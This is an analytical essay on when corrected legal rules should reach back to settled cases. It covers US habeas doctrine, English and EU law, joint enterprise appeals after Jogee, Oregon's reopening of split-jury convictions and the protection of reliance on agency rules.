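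Kenneth Bousley pleaded guilty in 1990 to "using" a gun in connection with drug dealing. Five years later the Supreme Court held that "using" a gun means actively employing it, not merely keeping it near drugs. In *Bousley v. United States* (1998), the Court held that *Teague* does not apply when a court decides what a criminal statute means. Congress defines federal crimes, so a prisoner whose conduct falls outside the statute is being held for something Congress never made criminal.

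Bousley still faced an ordinary procedural obstacle because he had not raised the point on appeal. The Court let him try to overcome it by showing that he was actually innocent. He also had to show that he was innocent of any more serious charges that prosecutors had dropped in return for his plea. That condition is sensible because correcting one part of a bargain without looking at the rest can leave someone better off than if the mistake had never happened.

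The exception covers punishments as well as crimes. Henry Montgomery was 17 when he killed a deputy sheriff in Louisiana in 1963, and received an automatic sentence of life without parole. In 2012 the Supreme Court prohibited such automatic sentences for people under 18. *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016) made that ruling retroactive and held that state courts, like federal courts, must apply new substantive constitutional rules to final cases. The dissenters thought the 2012 rule was procedural, since it required a judge to consider the offender's youth before choosing a sentence. The majority answered that this requirement enforced a substantive limit, because the Constitution forbids life without parole for most young offenders. Both descriptions are plausible, and Montgomery's chance of release depended on which one the Court accepted.

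To limit the work, the Court said that states could offer these prisoners parole hearings instead of resentencing everyone. A state could therefore correct the punishment without retrying crimes that were half a century old.

Even this protection has a large gap. Federal prisoners ordinarily get one chance to challenge a final conviction. In *Jones v. Hendrix* (2023), six justices held that Congress does not allow them a second merely because courts have since read the criminal statute more narrowly. A prisoner who filed too early can therefore remain in prison for conduct that was never a federal crime. Limiting repeated claims saves work, but here it defeats the purpose of reopening these cases.

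All these corrections concerned rules that were too strict or unfair to defendants. Courts are much more cautious about applying a correction to past conduct when the old reading was too lax. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), South Carolina's courts had stretched a law against entering land after a warning to cover two Black students who stayed at a lunch counter after being told to leave. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions, holding that a court may not apply a broader reading of a criminal law to earlier conduct if the change was "unexpected and indefensible" under the law as it stood. An acquittal also stands in the United States even if it rested on a mistake of law. Courts deliberately treat broader and narrower readings differently because people cannot obey a prohibition that does not yet exist, whereas a prisoner loses nothing when a court narrows a crime after the event.

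### England and the European Union

English courts have kept more of the declaratory theory than American ones. During the 1980s, many local councils made deals with banks that were in effect bets on interest rates. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that councils had no power to make them. Kleinwort Benson, a bank, sued to recover money it had paid more than six years earlier. The usual time limit had passed, but a longer one was available for payments made by mistake. Until this case, English law had refused refunds for mistakes about the law rather than facts.

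In *Kleinwort Benson v. Lincoln City Council* (1998), the House of Lords abolished the rule that money paid under a mistake of law generally could not be recovered. By three votes to two, it also held that a payer is mistaken if a later ruling shows that the law was not what he believed, even if he followed the settled view of the time. Lord Goff thought retroactivity was "an inevitable attribute of judicial decision-making", though he did not believe that judges reveal a perfect law that has always existed. The dissenters replied that someone who pays what the law of the time requires has made no mistake. They describe the payer's state of mind more accurately, but the majority's approach does more to return money to the person who should have had it.

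In *National Westminster Bank v. Spectrum Plus* (2005), the House of Lords considered whether an English court could ever limit a correction to the future. A 1979 ruling had led banks to believe that a common form of loan agreement put them ahead of certain other creditors when a borrower became insolvent. The House of Lords held that the ruling was wrong and refused to confine its decision to later loans, although lenders had used the agreement for 25 years. Those lenders had relied on the decision of a single trial judge, which a higher court was always free to overrule. Several of the judges said that a court could limit a correction to the future in a wholly exceptional case, where applying it retroactively would have gravely unfair and disruptive consequences.

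Lord Nicholls drew a distinction in that case that suits mistaken safety reasons well. He thought the declaratory theory still applied when a court overrules a decision because it was wrong from the start, but not when the court is responding to changes in society, since the old decision may have been right in its time. Canada's Supreme Court reasons similarly and may limit the retroactive effect of a ruling that develops new law. Australia's highest court rejects prospective overruling on the ground that keeping an admitted error in force would be "a perversion of judicial power", as quoted by Beswick.

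The EU's Court of Justice is more willing to set a starting date for its rulings. Gabrielle Defrenne, an air hostess with the Belgian airline Sabena, earned less than male colleagues doing the same work. In *Defrenne v. Sabena* (1976), the court held that workers could enforce the European treaty's equal pay rule in national courts. This exposed employers across Europe to claims for years of back pay. Governments had been slow to apply the rule, and the European Commission had not taken them to court, so employers had some reason to think their pay was lawful. The court barred claims for periods before its judgment, except from workers who had already started proceedings or made an equivalent claim.

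In later cases, the court turned this into a test with two conditions. The people concerned must have acted in good faith, and retroactive correction must risk serious difficulties. A large cost to a government is not enough by itself. The court must also impose the limit in the same judgment that first gives the interpretation, so that it cannot restrict claims later, once it sees who is making them.

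*Defrenne* avoids the worst feature of American balancing, which is that people who have already sued can lose merely because someone else's case came first. Its weakness is that a woman who had been underpaid until the previous week got no back pay if she had not yet complained, while a colleague who had complained a day earlier could claim years of it.

For final decisions by public authorities, the EU uses conditions instead of a date. The Dutch poultry and eggs board, a public body, had made the exporter Kühne & Heitz repay export subsidies because it thought the company had classified its chicken parts wrongly. The company lost its final appeal in 1991. Three years later the Court of Justice interpreted the classification in a way that supported the company. *Kühne & Heitz* (2004) held that an authority must re-examine a final decision in these circumstances if:

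1. national law gives it the power to reopen the decision
2. the decision became final because a national court of last resort upheld it
3. that court misread EU law, as a later Court of Justice ruling shows, and had not asked the Court of Justice for guidance
4. the person complained to the authority immediately after learning of the later ruling

The authority only has to review its decision, taking account of other people's interests. In *Kempter* (2008), the Court of Justice added that EU law sets no deadline for requests for review, though countries may set reasonable ones. The test mainly helps people who used every appeal and lost through a court's error. It helps much less when someone accepted the original decision because a lawyer correctly told her she would lose.

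### Ordinary limits on old claims

Beswick would drop special rules about retroactivity and rely on limits that the law already places on every claim. Someone who had lost in a final judgment could not sue again, and the statutory time limit would bar late claims. Laches, the rule against unreasonable delay, would cover exceptional cases in which a defendant still faced crushing liability.

The time limit largely determines how far back a correction reaches under this scheme, so it matters when the limit starts to run. Beswick starts it when the person suffers the wrong and could have sued, even if every precedent was then against the claim. He reasons that new rulings only exist because somebody sued when the law looked hopeless, so those who wait to see how that case turns out should bear the risk of waiting. Defendants would also have to prove that the delay harmed them, whereas under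 *Chevron Oil* a general appeal to reliance could be enough.

Rhodes reaches a similar conclusion about same-sex marriage in *Loving Retroactivity*. Opponents of benefits for same-sex couples told the Texas Supreme Court that applying the 2015 marriage ruling to the past would cause "chaos and bedlam", with long-separated couples discovering that they were married. Rhodes answers that time limits and settled judgments already protect most old transactions, and that the ruling gave couples a right to marry without declaring them already married. Reading a correction carefully can therefore show that much of the feared disruption would not happen, even if no one limits how far back the correction reaches.

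If the time limit for claims starts too late, a correction can reach back decades, as it did in English tax cases. After *Kleinwort Benson*, courts held that a taxpayer could not discover a mistake about disputed law until a final court had ruled on it. Each new ruling therefore restarted the time limit, and companies claimed back taxes paid as long ago as 1973. The UK Supreme Court abandoned this approach in 2020, and the time limit now starts when the claimant could, with reasonable diligence, have known that it had a worthwhile claim.

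Beswick's proposal is more precise than a single cut-off date, because it separates people who complained promptly from those who waited. But he acknowledges a legal difficulty, which is that the US Supreme Court has held that laches cannot block a claim for damages brought within a statutory time limit. He suggests ways round this, such as treating refunds as a different kind of claim, but they would need courts to stretch or change existing law.

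The best reply to Beswick is that his scheme asks too much of ordinary people. Most people who learn that settled law is against them sensibly decide not to sue. Huson would have lost under Beswick's approach unless some other doctrine saved his claim, because he did not sue within a year, even though courts at the time thought he had longer. Beswick rightly says that ignorance and poverty are problems for civil litigation generally, and that class actions and outside funding reduce them. But a rule that rewards vigilance will still tend to favour companies with lawyers.

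The legal scholar Jill Fisch offers a better account of reliance. She distinguishes long-settled, predictable rules from those already in doubt, and would protect people who relied on the settled ones. Beswick's point that long public litigation gives warning of a new ruling holds for someone who acted while the case was in the courts, but not for someone who acted ten years before anyone sued.

Beswick's limits are therefore most useful when people could have discovered the mistake and had a realistic way to challenge it. If either was missing, delay is a poor measure of how much a claim deserves. Facebook's users could not have known that the company had lost its own exception, so it would be unreasonable to count three years of silence against them. Prisoners' cases are different, and Beswick leaves criminal law out of his proposal. A civil defendant who has spent an old refund may be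 worse off if they have to find the money now, but a state has no comparable reason to keep holding someone whose conduct was lawful.

### Where each system draws the line

A civil claim that nobody has taken to court stays open until the time limit for suing passes. "Open" has this meaning in the table.

| System | Type of error | Open case | Final case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal law | Unfair procedure | Corrected rule applies (*Griffith*) | No reopening in federal court under a new rule (*Teague*, *Edwards*); states may allow it (*Danforth*) |
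| US criminal law | Conduct was never a crime, or the Constitution forbids the punishment | Corrected rule applies | Reopening available (*Bousley*, *Montgomery*), but often not on a federal prisoner's second challenge (*Jones*) |
| US criminal law | Old reading was too lax | Old reading still protects earlier conduct if the change was unexpected and indefensible (*Bouie*) | Acquittal stands |
| US civil cases under federal law | Court misread the law | Corrected rule applies to past events (*Harper*) | Judgment stands |
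| US civil cases under state law | Court misread the law | Each state chooses (*Sunburst*) | Judgment normally stands |
| English civil law | Court misread the law | Corrected rule applies, with a possible exception for grave unfairness and disruption (*Spectrum Plus*); mistaken payments are recoverable (*Kleinwort Benson*) | Judgment normally stands |
| EU law | Court or authority misread EU law | Corrected rule applies unless the Court of Justice sets a starting date because of good faith and serious difficulties (*Defrenne*) | Authority must re-examine its decision if the four conditions hold (*Kühne & Heitz*) |

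## What happened to old convictions in England, Louisiana and Oregon

The case for leaving final convictions alone rests largely on a prediction that reopening them would overwhelm the courts, and England, Louisiana and Oregon have each had to decide whether to believe it. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court admitted that English judges had defined murder too broadly for about thirty years, but almost nobody convicted under the old definition has benefited. After the US Supreme Court ended split-jury convictions for serious crimes in 2020, Louisiana left its final convictions in place, while Oregon reopened its own and later counted the cases.

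### How English law took a wrong turn

In June 2011 Mohammed Hirsi stabbed Paul Fyfe to death at a house in Leicester while Hirsi's friend Ameen Jogee stood outside with a bottle, shouting encouragement. The judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he encouraged the attack and realised that Hirsi might stab Fyfe with intent to cause serious harm. The jury convicted both men of murder.

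The judge was applying a rule from *Chan Wing-Siu* (1984), a case about three men who took knives to a robbery in Hong Kong. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, held that each robber was guilty of a further crime committed by another if he had foreseen that the other might commit it. The House of Lords adopted the rule for England in 1997.

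The Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals*, a consultation summary from the body that advises the UK government on law reform, explains the rule with an example. Two people agree to burgle a house, and one of them stabs the householder, intending serious harm. If the householder dies, the stabber is guilty of murder. Under the old rule, the other burglar was also guilty of murder if he had foreseen that this might happen, even if he hoped it wouldn't.

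In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court rejected the rule that foreseeing an accomplice's crime was enough to make someone guilty of it. A burglar who expects a stabbing may well intend to help with it, and a jury may infer that he does, but his foresight is only evidence of that intention. The intention can also be conditional. Two burglars who agree to stab the householder if he wakes up both intend the stabbing, even if they hope he stays asleep.

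The court thought the old rule had been wrong from the start. Earlier judges had treated foresight as evidence of intent, and the Privy Council had misread them as saying that foresight was enough for guilt. The rule also treated accomplices more harshly than killers, who were guilty of murder only if they intended death or serious harm. An accomplice could be guilty just for realising that the killer might act with that intent. Because judges had created the rule, the court saw no need to wait for Parliament to remove it.

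Few accomplices would have gone free under the corrected rule, because someone who joins in violence that leads to a death is usually still guilty of manslaughter. But murder carries an automatic life sentence, while a judge can fit a manslaughter sentence to the offender. Jogee's case was still open, so the court set aside his murder conviction, and a second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

The court offered much less to people whose appeals had run out. It said their convictions would not be overturned automatically, for two reasons. First, although the mistake mattered in principle, it may have made no difference in a particular trial, because the jury might have found that the accomplice intended the killing anyway. Second, the Court of Appeal had long refused late appeals from people correctly convicted under the law at the time, unless they could show "substantial injustice".

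### What a late applicant must show

Anyone convicted in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, has 28 days to apply for permission to appeal. After that they need an extension of time. A prisoner who relies on a corrected rule must show substantial injustice to get an extension, which a prisoner with new evidence does not have to do.

Later in 2016, in *R v Johnson*, the Court of Appeal explained what this involves. It asks mainly how strong the case is that the corrected rule would in fact have made a difference:

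- If the group planned violence with a weapon, the jury could easily have inferred that everyone intended serious harm, so an application will probably fail.
- If the group planned a crime without violence, an applicant has a better chance.
- The court also considers whether the applicant was guilty of some other, less serious crime.

The court added that the age of the conviction doesn't matter, because an old injustice is still an injustice. It then rejected all the appeals before it.

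The Court of Appeal did quash John Crilly's murder conviction, in 2018. He and another man had broken into a house in Manchester that they believed was empty. They found its elderly owner at home, and the other man punched and killed him. A jury convicted Crilly of murder in 2005. His case was close to the favourable end of the range in *Johnson*, because the two men had planned a burglary and not an attack. After the murder conviction was quashed, he admitted manslaughter and went free, having spent thirteen years in prison.

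The Law Commission reports that by February 2025 the Court of Appeal had allowed only two appeals of this kind since *Jogee*. That is very few for a rule that lasted thirty years, but it doesn't prove that the test is too strict. Prosecutors seldom argued their cases on foresight alone, so the mistake may have affected few verdicts. Nobody can tell which ones, because judges often mentioned foresight in their instructions, juries give no reasons, and the law keeps their discussions secret. The Court of Appeal makes the prisoner prove what the jury decided, so the prisoner loses when the record doesn't show it.

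This seems the wrong way round. When an institution's own records leave doubt, the doubt should count against the institution. Here the courts wrote the faulty instruction, and they keep the jury's reasoning secret.

Alex Henry's case shows why the difference between foreseeing a crime and intending it can matter. A jury convicted him of murder in 2014 after a street confrontation in which one of his friends used a knife. Gerry (2026), who is Henry's barrister, writes in *Autism and the criminal law* that Henry threw a punch and his phone, ran away and learned of the knife only later. Doctors diagnosed his autism after he was sentenced, so the jury never heard that he might struggle to predict what other people would do. The Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal late and treated his autism as immaterial to his guilt. He is serving a life sentence with a minimum of 19 years. His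 case is now back with the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send cases to the Court of Appeal.

### Whether to keep the test

The Law Commission doubts that the courts apply the test consistently. In joint enterprise cases, where several people face trial for one crime, the Court of Appeal asks whether the conviction was unjust. In other cases it asks whether the conviction is still causing injustice. For example, courts used to deny a defence to some asylum seekers who had travelled on false documents because they had passed through a safe country before reaching the UK. After the law changed, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Ordu* (2017) that these people had to show both that they would have been acquitted under the corrected law and that the conviction was still causing them some injustice.

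The Law Commission suggested in its consultation that people should be able to appeal if, under the corrected law, they *may* not have been convicted of the same or a comparable offence. The test in *Johnson* is whether the correction *would* have made a difference. When nobody can tell what the jury thought, the choice between "may" and "would" largely decides the result.

The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to the Law Commission Consultation ‘Criminal Appeals’* (2025) defends an extra test for late appeals based on a change in the law. The association, which represents barristers in criminal cases, attributes most of the criticism of the test to how the Court of Appeal has applied it. It accepts that there is "a strong argument" that people convicted of murder instead of manslaughter have suffered a substantial injustice. But it expects "hundreds if not thousands" of appeals if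 the threshold is too low, because lawyers could reopen old cases whenever a court reinterpreted a crime or a rule of evidence. Many of these cases might go for retrial in Crown Courts that already have long backlogs. The association also worries that judges would avoid correcting important points of law for fear of the consequences, much as Kavanaugh argued in the United States.

Campaigners want to abolish the test. *Response to Law Commission Issues Paper* (2023), by APPEAL, a charity that investigates miscarriages of justice, reports concern that the test prevents courts from correcting joint enterprise convictions in which the defendants' race played a part. The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law, reported that the CCRC also wanted the Law Commission to consider urgently whether to remove the test.

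Replying to the Criminal Bar Association in The Justice Gap, Gerry objects on moral grounds that no court should ration justice by workload, and she also makes two legal objections. The first is that *Jogee* corrected an error and so should not count as a change in the law. That describes the Supreme Court's decision quite well, but it doesn't exempt prisoners from the test, because the same judges who called the old rule a mistake still expected late applicants to show substantial injustice. Her second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the test has brought back a power Parliament abolished in the 1990s. That power let appeal judges uphold a conviction despite an error at trial if they thought it should stand, and judges applying the test do have to decide for themselves what a properly instructed jury would have done.

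The fear of a flood of appeals also looks weaker given the other filters. Without the substantial injustice test, a late applicant would still need an extension of time and an arguable case. According to Criminal Bar Association figures, single judges of the Court of Appeal grant only 18% of applications for permission to appeal. Not every murder case would need a retrial, because the court can replace a murder conviction with one for manslaughter. The court would still have to read every application, which is a real burden, but it should reduce that burden by rejecting weak cases quickly rather than by demanding proof that applicants with strong cases cannot provide.

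The Law Commission's 2025 proposal on the test is provisional. In its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), published in June, the Commission still expected to publish a final report on criminal appeals during 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

### Split juries in Louisiana and Oregon

In most of the United States, all twelve jurors had to agree before a court could convict someone of a serious crime. Louisiana dropped this requirement in 1898, at a convention called to secure white supremacy, so that a few Black jurors could not block a verdict. Oregon followed in 1934. The Oregon Encyclopedia's *Non-Unanimous Jury Law in Oregon* traces that state's change to the murder trial of Jacob Silverman, a Portland hotel owner. Supporters argued publicly that one stubborn juror should not be able to save a guilty man. But the Oregon Supreme Court later linked the change to the rise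 of the Ku Klux Klan and to efforts to weaken minorities' influence on juries, according to the ABA Journal's *Unanimous jury requirement applies to older criminal cases, top state court rules*.

The US Supreme Court allowed split verdicts in 1972. Louisiana's voters abolished them in 2018, but only for crimes committed from 2019 onwards. *Ramos* then overruled the 1972 decision, so people in Louisiana and Oregon whose appeals were still open could challenge their split verdicts. After *Edwards*, prisoners whose convictions were final depended on the states for relief.

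In October 2022, Louisiana's Supreme Court held in *State v. Reddick* that *Ramos* did not apply to Reginald Reddick, whom a jury had convicted of murder in the 1990s by ten votes to two. The court followed the federal approach in *Teague*, which it had voluntarily adopted thirty years earlier. It left the state legislature free to act. Advocates for the prisoners estimated that about 1,500 people convicted by split verdicts were still in Louisiana's prisons.

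Oregon's Supreme Court ruled the other way two months later. Jacob Watkins had four felony convictions from split verdicts, all final for years before *Ramos*. In *Watkins v. Ackley* (2022), the court relied on Oregon's statute on reopening convictions instead of the federal test. Willamette Law Online's *Watkins v. Ackley* (2022) explains that the statute covers a denial of rights that was "consequential" in the case and offends the judges' sense of fairness. The court found that split verdicts meet this standard because they let a biased majority ignore jurors who disagree, which increases the risk of an unfair result. It also said that not every constitutional violation would qualify.

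A prisoner in Oregon therefore has to prove much less than one in England. Anyone who can show that the jury was split is entitled to relief, without having to show that a unanimous jury would have acquitted.

### The caseload in Oregon

Before the ruling, the news organisation InvestigateWest estimated that Watkins's appeal could affect 250 to 300 other prisoners. Robbins (2025), in *Nonunanimous Jury Conviction Caseloads*, told the state legislature that, by the Oregon Department of Justice's count, more than 700 people raised *Ramos* in ordinary appeals between 2020 and 2024. Courts reversed almost 500 of their convictions at least in part and sent them back for new trials. Most of the other appeals failed because nothing showed that the jury had been split.

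At least 850 prisoners with final convictions also filed petitions. That is about three times the early estimate, but many of them had little to do with split verdicts. Some of the prisoners had pleaded guilty, so no jury had convicted them, and in other cases nobody had asked the jurors how they voted. The department gives these figures for each year:

| Year | Petitions filed against final convictions | Petitions resolved | Ordinary appeals resolved |
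|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103 | not given | not given |
| 2020 | 315 | 3 | 247 |
| 2021 | 214 | 59 | 322 |
| 2022 | 49 | 66 | 120 |
| 2023 | 121 | 324 | 42 |
| 2024 | 48 | 256 | 14 |

Prisoners filed four-fifths of the petitions against final convictions before the end of 2022. The court did not decide *Watkins* until 30 December 2022, so its decision to reopen old convictions did not cause most of the petitions. Prisoners filed because *Ramos* gave them an argument and nobody yet knew whether it would succeed. A refusal to reopen old convictions in 2022 would have come too late to prevent most of these petitions, but it would have let the state dispose of them without new trials.

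Oregon's backlog followed the same pattern. The number of pending petitions of every kind against final convictions rose from 1,022 in 2019 to 1,563 in 2021. After *Watkins* gave courts a simple test, they resolved 580 split-verdict petitions in two years, and the total pending fell to 1,211 by 2024. About 120 split-verdict petitions were still pending early in 2025. The department expected to finish most or all of them by mid-2027, but warned that more might arrive because a separate 2024 ruling had removed the filing deadline in many cases.

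These figures cover only part of the work. District attorneys handled petitions from people who had already left prison, and the count of 850 excludes them. When a court grants a petition, the case goes back to local prosecutors, who must retry it, drop it or reach a deal. The department does not report how often each happened, or how many people were convicted again at retrial. It also cannot say what the litigation cost, because its lawyers record their time by case and many of the cases raised other claims.

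The department also does not report how the process affected victims. Some victims and their supporters told InvestigateWest that defendants should not always get another chance. A retrial may require a victim to testify again, as Kavanaugh warned in *Edwards*, and if prosecutors drop the case, the victim loses a verdict that had seemed settled. Oregon could have reduced these harms, but not eliminated them, by offering victims support and early notice. The harms should count against reopening convictions even though nobody has measured them.

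### How far Oregon answers the fear of a flood

Oregon's experience is good evidence that a state can reopen hundreds of final convictions and keep its courts functioning. The petitions came mostly in one wave, and the courts had dealt with most of them within two years of *Watkins*. Oregon's experience is much weaker evidence about total cost, because the department's figures exclude retrials, the most expensive step.

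Louisiana might have had a harder time than Oregon. By the advocates' estimate, it had several times as many prisoners to consider, and its split juries could impose life sentences for murder. Oregon had always required a unanimous jury for first-degree murder, so its split-verdict cases left out some of the gravest crimes, which prosecutors usually feel they must retry however old the evidence is. But Louisiana's prisoners also had more to lose, since many would otherwise die in prison. The difference therefore doesn't clearly favour leaving their convictions alone.

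The comparison with England is less direct. Oregon could identify a split verdict from the record if the court had asked the jurors how they voted. An English judge's instructions can show that a jury heard the wrong rule, but not whether the jury relied on it, so each case would take longer to sort. However, the Court of Appeal could settle many English cases by substituting a manslaughter conviction, while Oregon often needed a new trial.

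The English mistake was also more fundamental, because the rule in *Chan Wing-Siu* let courts convict people of murder for a state of mind that does not amount to murder. A split jury, by contrast, may well convict a guilty person, which is why federal courts treat unanimity as procedural and leave final convictions alone. US courts are usually most willing to reopen a conviction when the defendant's conduct was never that crime under the law. By that standard, England has a stronger reason to review old convictions than Oregon had.

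England could test the fear of a flood of appeals without reopening every old conviction at once. The Court of Appeal or the CCRC could begin with prisoners who, like Crilly, were in a group that had planned no violence and were convicted by a jury told that foresight was enough. Both facts should appear in the trial record, so lawyers could find these cases without guessing what the jurors thought. Correcting a few such cases would take little work, while finding many would make it much harder to believe that the old rule had rarely mattered.

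## Weighing what people did in reliance on the old rule

Reopening old verdicts in Oregon put a heavy burden on courts, prosecutors and victims, but few people had made plans that assumed split juries would last. Outside criminal law, people who did what the old rule allowed or required often lose something when it is corrected. A factory may have bought equipment to comply with the rule, and an engineer may have chosen a job because of it.

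An institution can work out how much such losses should count by asking, in order:

1. Who relied on the old rule?
2. What statement did they rely on?
3. Was it reasonable to expect the rule to last?
4. What did they spend or give up because of it?
5. Can the institution repair that loss without keeping the error?
6. Who bears the cost if the error stays?

Many reliance claims fail because the institution never said what people thought it had. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the US Food and Drug Administration had changed what evidence it wanted after they applied to sell their products. The Supreme Court unanimously found that the agency had never committed itself in its guidance to accepting the kind of evidence they sent. Other claims fail because the rule made no difference, as when a firm would have bought the same equipment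 without it.

Institutions tend to neglect the harm done by leaving the error in place. People who relied on the rule know that they did and can attend a hearing, while the people it harms may not know that it affects them.

### What US agencies owe people who relied on them

US agencies may change their policies, but they must consider people who relied on the old ones. The Federal Communications Commission long tolerated isolated swear words in broadcasts. In 2004 it decided that even one could be indecent, and it later condemned two awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003.

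In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's change of policy by five votes to four. It held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts facts it found earlier, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. An agency that corrects a mistaken safety reason will usually have to do this, because admitting the mistake contradicts its earlier findings.

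The Commission had not fined Fox, since the shows aired before the policy changed. In 2012 the Court set aside even the findings of indecency, because Fox had received no fair warning.

The Department of Labor explained itself much less well in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). From 1978 it had treated service advisors at car dealerships, who sell repairs to customers, as exempt from overtime pay. It reversed that position in 2011 with almost no explanation. Dealers had negotiated pay around the exemption for decades and could owe large sums without it. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the new rule because the department had not dealt with this reliance. (Two years later the Court decided that the advisors were exempt after all.)

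The Department of Homeland Security made a similar mistake in *Regents*. Many of the immigrants it had protected from deportation had started degrees, careers and families under the programme. The government answered that it had granted protection for only two years at a time and had promised no rights. The Supreme Court accepted that this might weaken the immigrants' claims, but held that the department had to weigh those claims before ending the programme. The department could have considered, for example, letting people finish a degree, military service or medical treatment. It did not have to keep the programme, and was free to decide that other interests mattered more.

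Courts use a different test when an agency applies a new rule to past conduct. In *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. NLRB* (1972), a bottling company had replaced workers who went on strike. When jobs opened up later, it did not offer them to the strikers, and the National Labor Relations Board's rules at the time did not require it to. The Board then changed those rules in another case and held the company liable under the new ones. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce that decision after weighing five factors:

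- whether this is the case in which the agency first adopted the new rule
- whether the new rule departs abruptly from settled practice or fills a gap in unsettled law
- how far the party relied on the old rule
- how heavy a burden retroactive correction would place on that party
- how strongly the purpose of the statute favours applying the new rule anyway

The first factor rewards people who challenge an old rule. The test resembles the *Chevron Oil* factors, but it has the advantage of depending on what the particular party did rather than on what people in general might have assumed. However, the test can bring back the unequal treatment of similar cases that *Griffith* ended in criminal appeals.

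### Discarding a method but keeping its results

The Supreme Court faced reliance on a much larger scale when it reconsidered how judges read statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The majority thought a 1946 statute on agency procedure had always required this, and therefore that judges had been using the wrong method for forty years.

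Both sides appealed to reliance. Before the ruling, *Chevron and Stare Decisis* argued for keeping the method and pointed out that federal appeals courts had relied on it in thousands of cases. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress and agencies had "assumed its existence" in much of their work, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce argued in a 2023 brief that *Chevron* itself undermined reliance. This is a fair point, because an agency could replace one reasonable reading with another after an election, and nobody could count on either.

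The majority nevertheless protected earlier rulings that had used the old method to uphold specific agency actions, saying they were "still subject to statutory stare decisis" (quoted in Nash, 2025). Stare decisis is the practice of following earlier decisions, and it is especially strong for statutes because Congress can amend them if courts misread them. Overturning one of these rulings requires a special reason, and the court's reliance on *Chevron* alone is not enough.

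Critics can fairly object that this gives old rulings more weight than they deserve. A judge applying *Chevron* often decided only that the agency's reading was reasonable, so no court may ever have asked whether it was the best one. Kagan, by contrast, worried that judges who disliked an old ruling would always find a special reason to overturn it. The strength of the protection is still uncertain. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), a study of how the Court has applied *Loper Bright*, lists statutory stare decisis among the unresolved questions.

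Keeping the results was still sensible for most statutes, because people often need a settled reading more than the best one. Safety findings are different, because a weak bridge that passed a faulty test is still weak after people have driven over it for years. An institution that discards a faulty safety test should keep the past results only if better evidence supports them.

### The economic case against protecting reliance

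Some scholars doubt that reliance deserves any protection. Michael Graetz argued in 1977 that people who invest under a tax law should expect Congress to change it, just as they expect prices to change. In 1986, Louis Kaplow extended the argument to legal change in general. On this view, compensating people when a rule changes is a kind of free insurance that encourages them to ignore the chance that the rule will change.

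Suppose some equipment costs 100. It will be worth 110 to the buyer if a rule lasts, which has an 80% chance, and nothing if the government repeals the rule. The buyer can expect:

- with no refund: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 0 = 88
- with a promised refund of 100 on repeal: 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 = 108

The promise of a refund turns the buyer's expected loss of 12 into an expected gain of 8, although the equipment is no more useful than before. Taxpayers can expect to pay 20, of which 8 is the buyer's gain and 12 is waste.

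The refund also makes the purchase profitable on average unless repeal is certain. If the chance that the rule lasts is p, the buyer can expect 110p + 100(1 − p), or 100 + 10p, in return for the 100 spent. Without a refund, a careful buyer would want p to be at least 91%. Safety rules raise a further problem because 110 is only what the equipment is worth to its buyer. If the old rule was too lax, some of that value may come at the expense of people the equipment endangers.

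This argument is sound when people can judge the chance of repeal, but much weaker when the mistake is hidden. If buyers reasonably thought the rule had a 99% chance of lasting, the equipment was worth 108.9 to them, and they were right to buy it whether or not they would get a refund. Only the institution could have checked its own reasoning, so making it pay gives the right party a reason to be careful.

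Fairness is another reason to refund people for what they spent under the old rule. Correcting the rule may benefit everyone slightly while ruining a few people who did as they were told. If the rule required them to buy equipment, the prospect of a refund cannot have tempted them into a bad purchase, because they had no choice.

Kaplow argues that people can protect themselves by buying insurance or spreading their investments. Large investors often can, but insurance against a regulator's mistakes is hard to find, and an engineer cannot divide her working life among many careers.

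The remaining reply comes from Kyle Logue, whom Rhodes contrasts with Kaplow. Logue argued that compensation can be efficient because governments benefit from committing themselves to their rules. Suppose the equipment protects the neighbours and costs 100, and the government wants people to buy it. Buyers who think the rule has an 80% chance of lasting need a return of 125 to break even, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. If they trust a promise to refund the price on repeal, a return of 100 is enough. So a government whose promises people believe can get the same protection with a much smaller subsidy.

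These replies justify compensating people whom the institution required or encouraged to rely on the old rule, provided they judged the risk sensibly, but not everyone who lost money. A partial refund can be a good compromise. In the original example, any refund below 60 would reduce the loss without making the bad purchase worthwhile.

### Notice, exemptions and compensation

An institution can protect people who relied on a rule without keeping the rule. The simplest way is not to penalise them for what they did under it. A 1947 US statute gives employers a defence if they underpaid workers because they followed a written ruling from the Labor Department's wage administrator in good faith, even if the ruling was wrong. Someone still bears the loss, in this case the workers who never get their overtime.

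A notice period lets people adjust before the corrected rule applies. It suits losses that shrink over time as contracts expire, machines wear out and students graduate. It is riskier when the old rule was too lax, because the harm continues until the deadline and people may rush to act while the old rule still applies.

Not applying a new rule to past conduct can also prevent most of the damage to people who relied on the old one. After the Supreme Court ended online sellers' sales tax exemption, states seemed not to be applying the ruling retroactively, according to a 2019 article that Beswick cites.

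Early warning reduces the need for a long notice period. Rhodes argues that courts can signal their doubts about a precedent and move away from it in small steps, so that people can adapt gradually and tell the court about problems it has missed. A regulator or company can give such warning more easily than a court, by announcing that a rule is under review.

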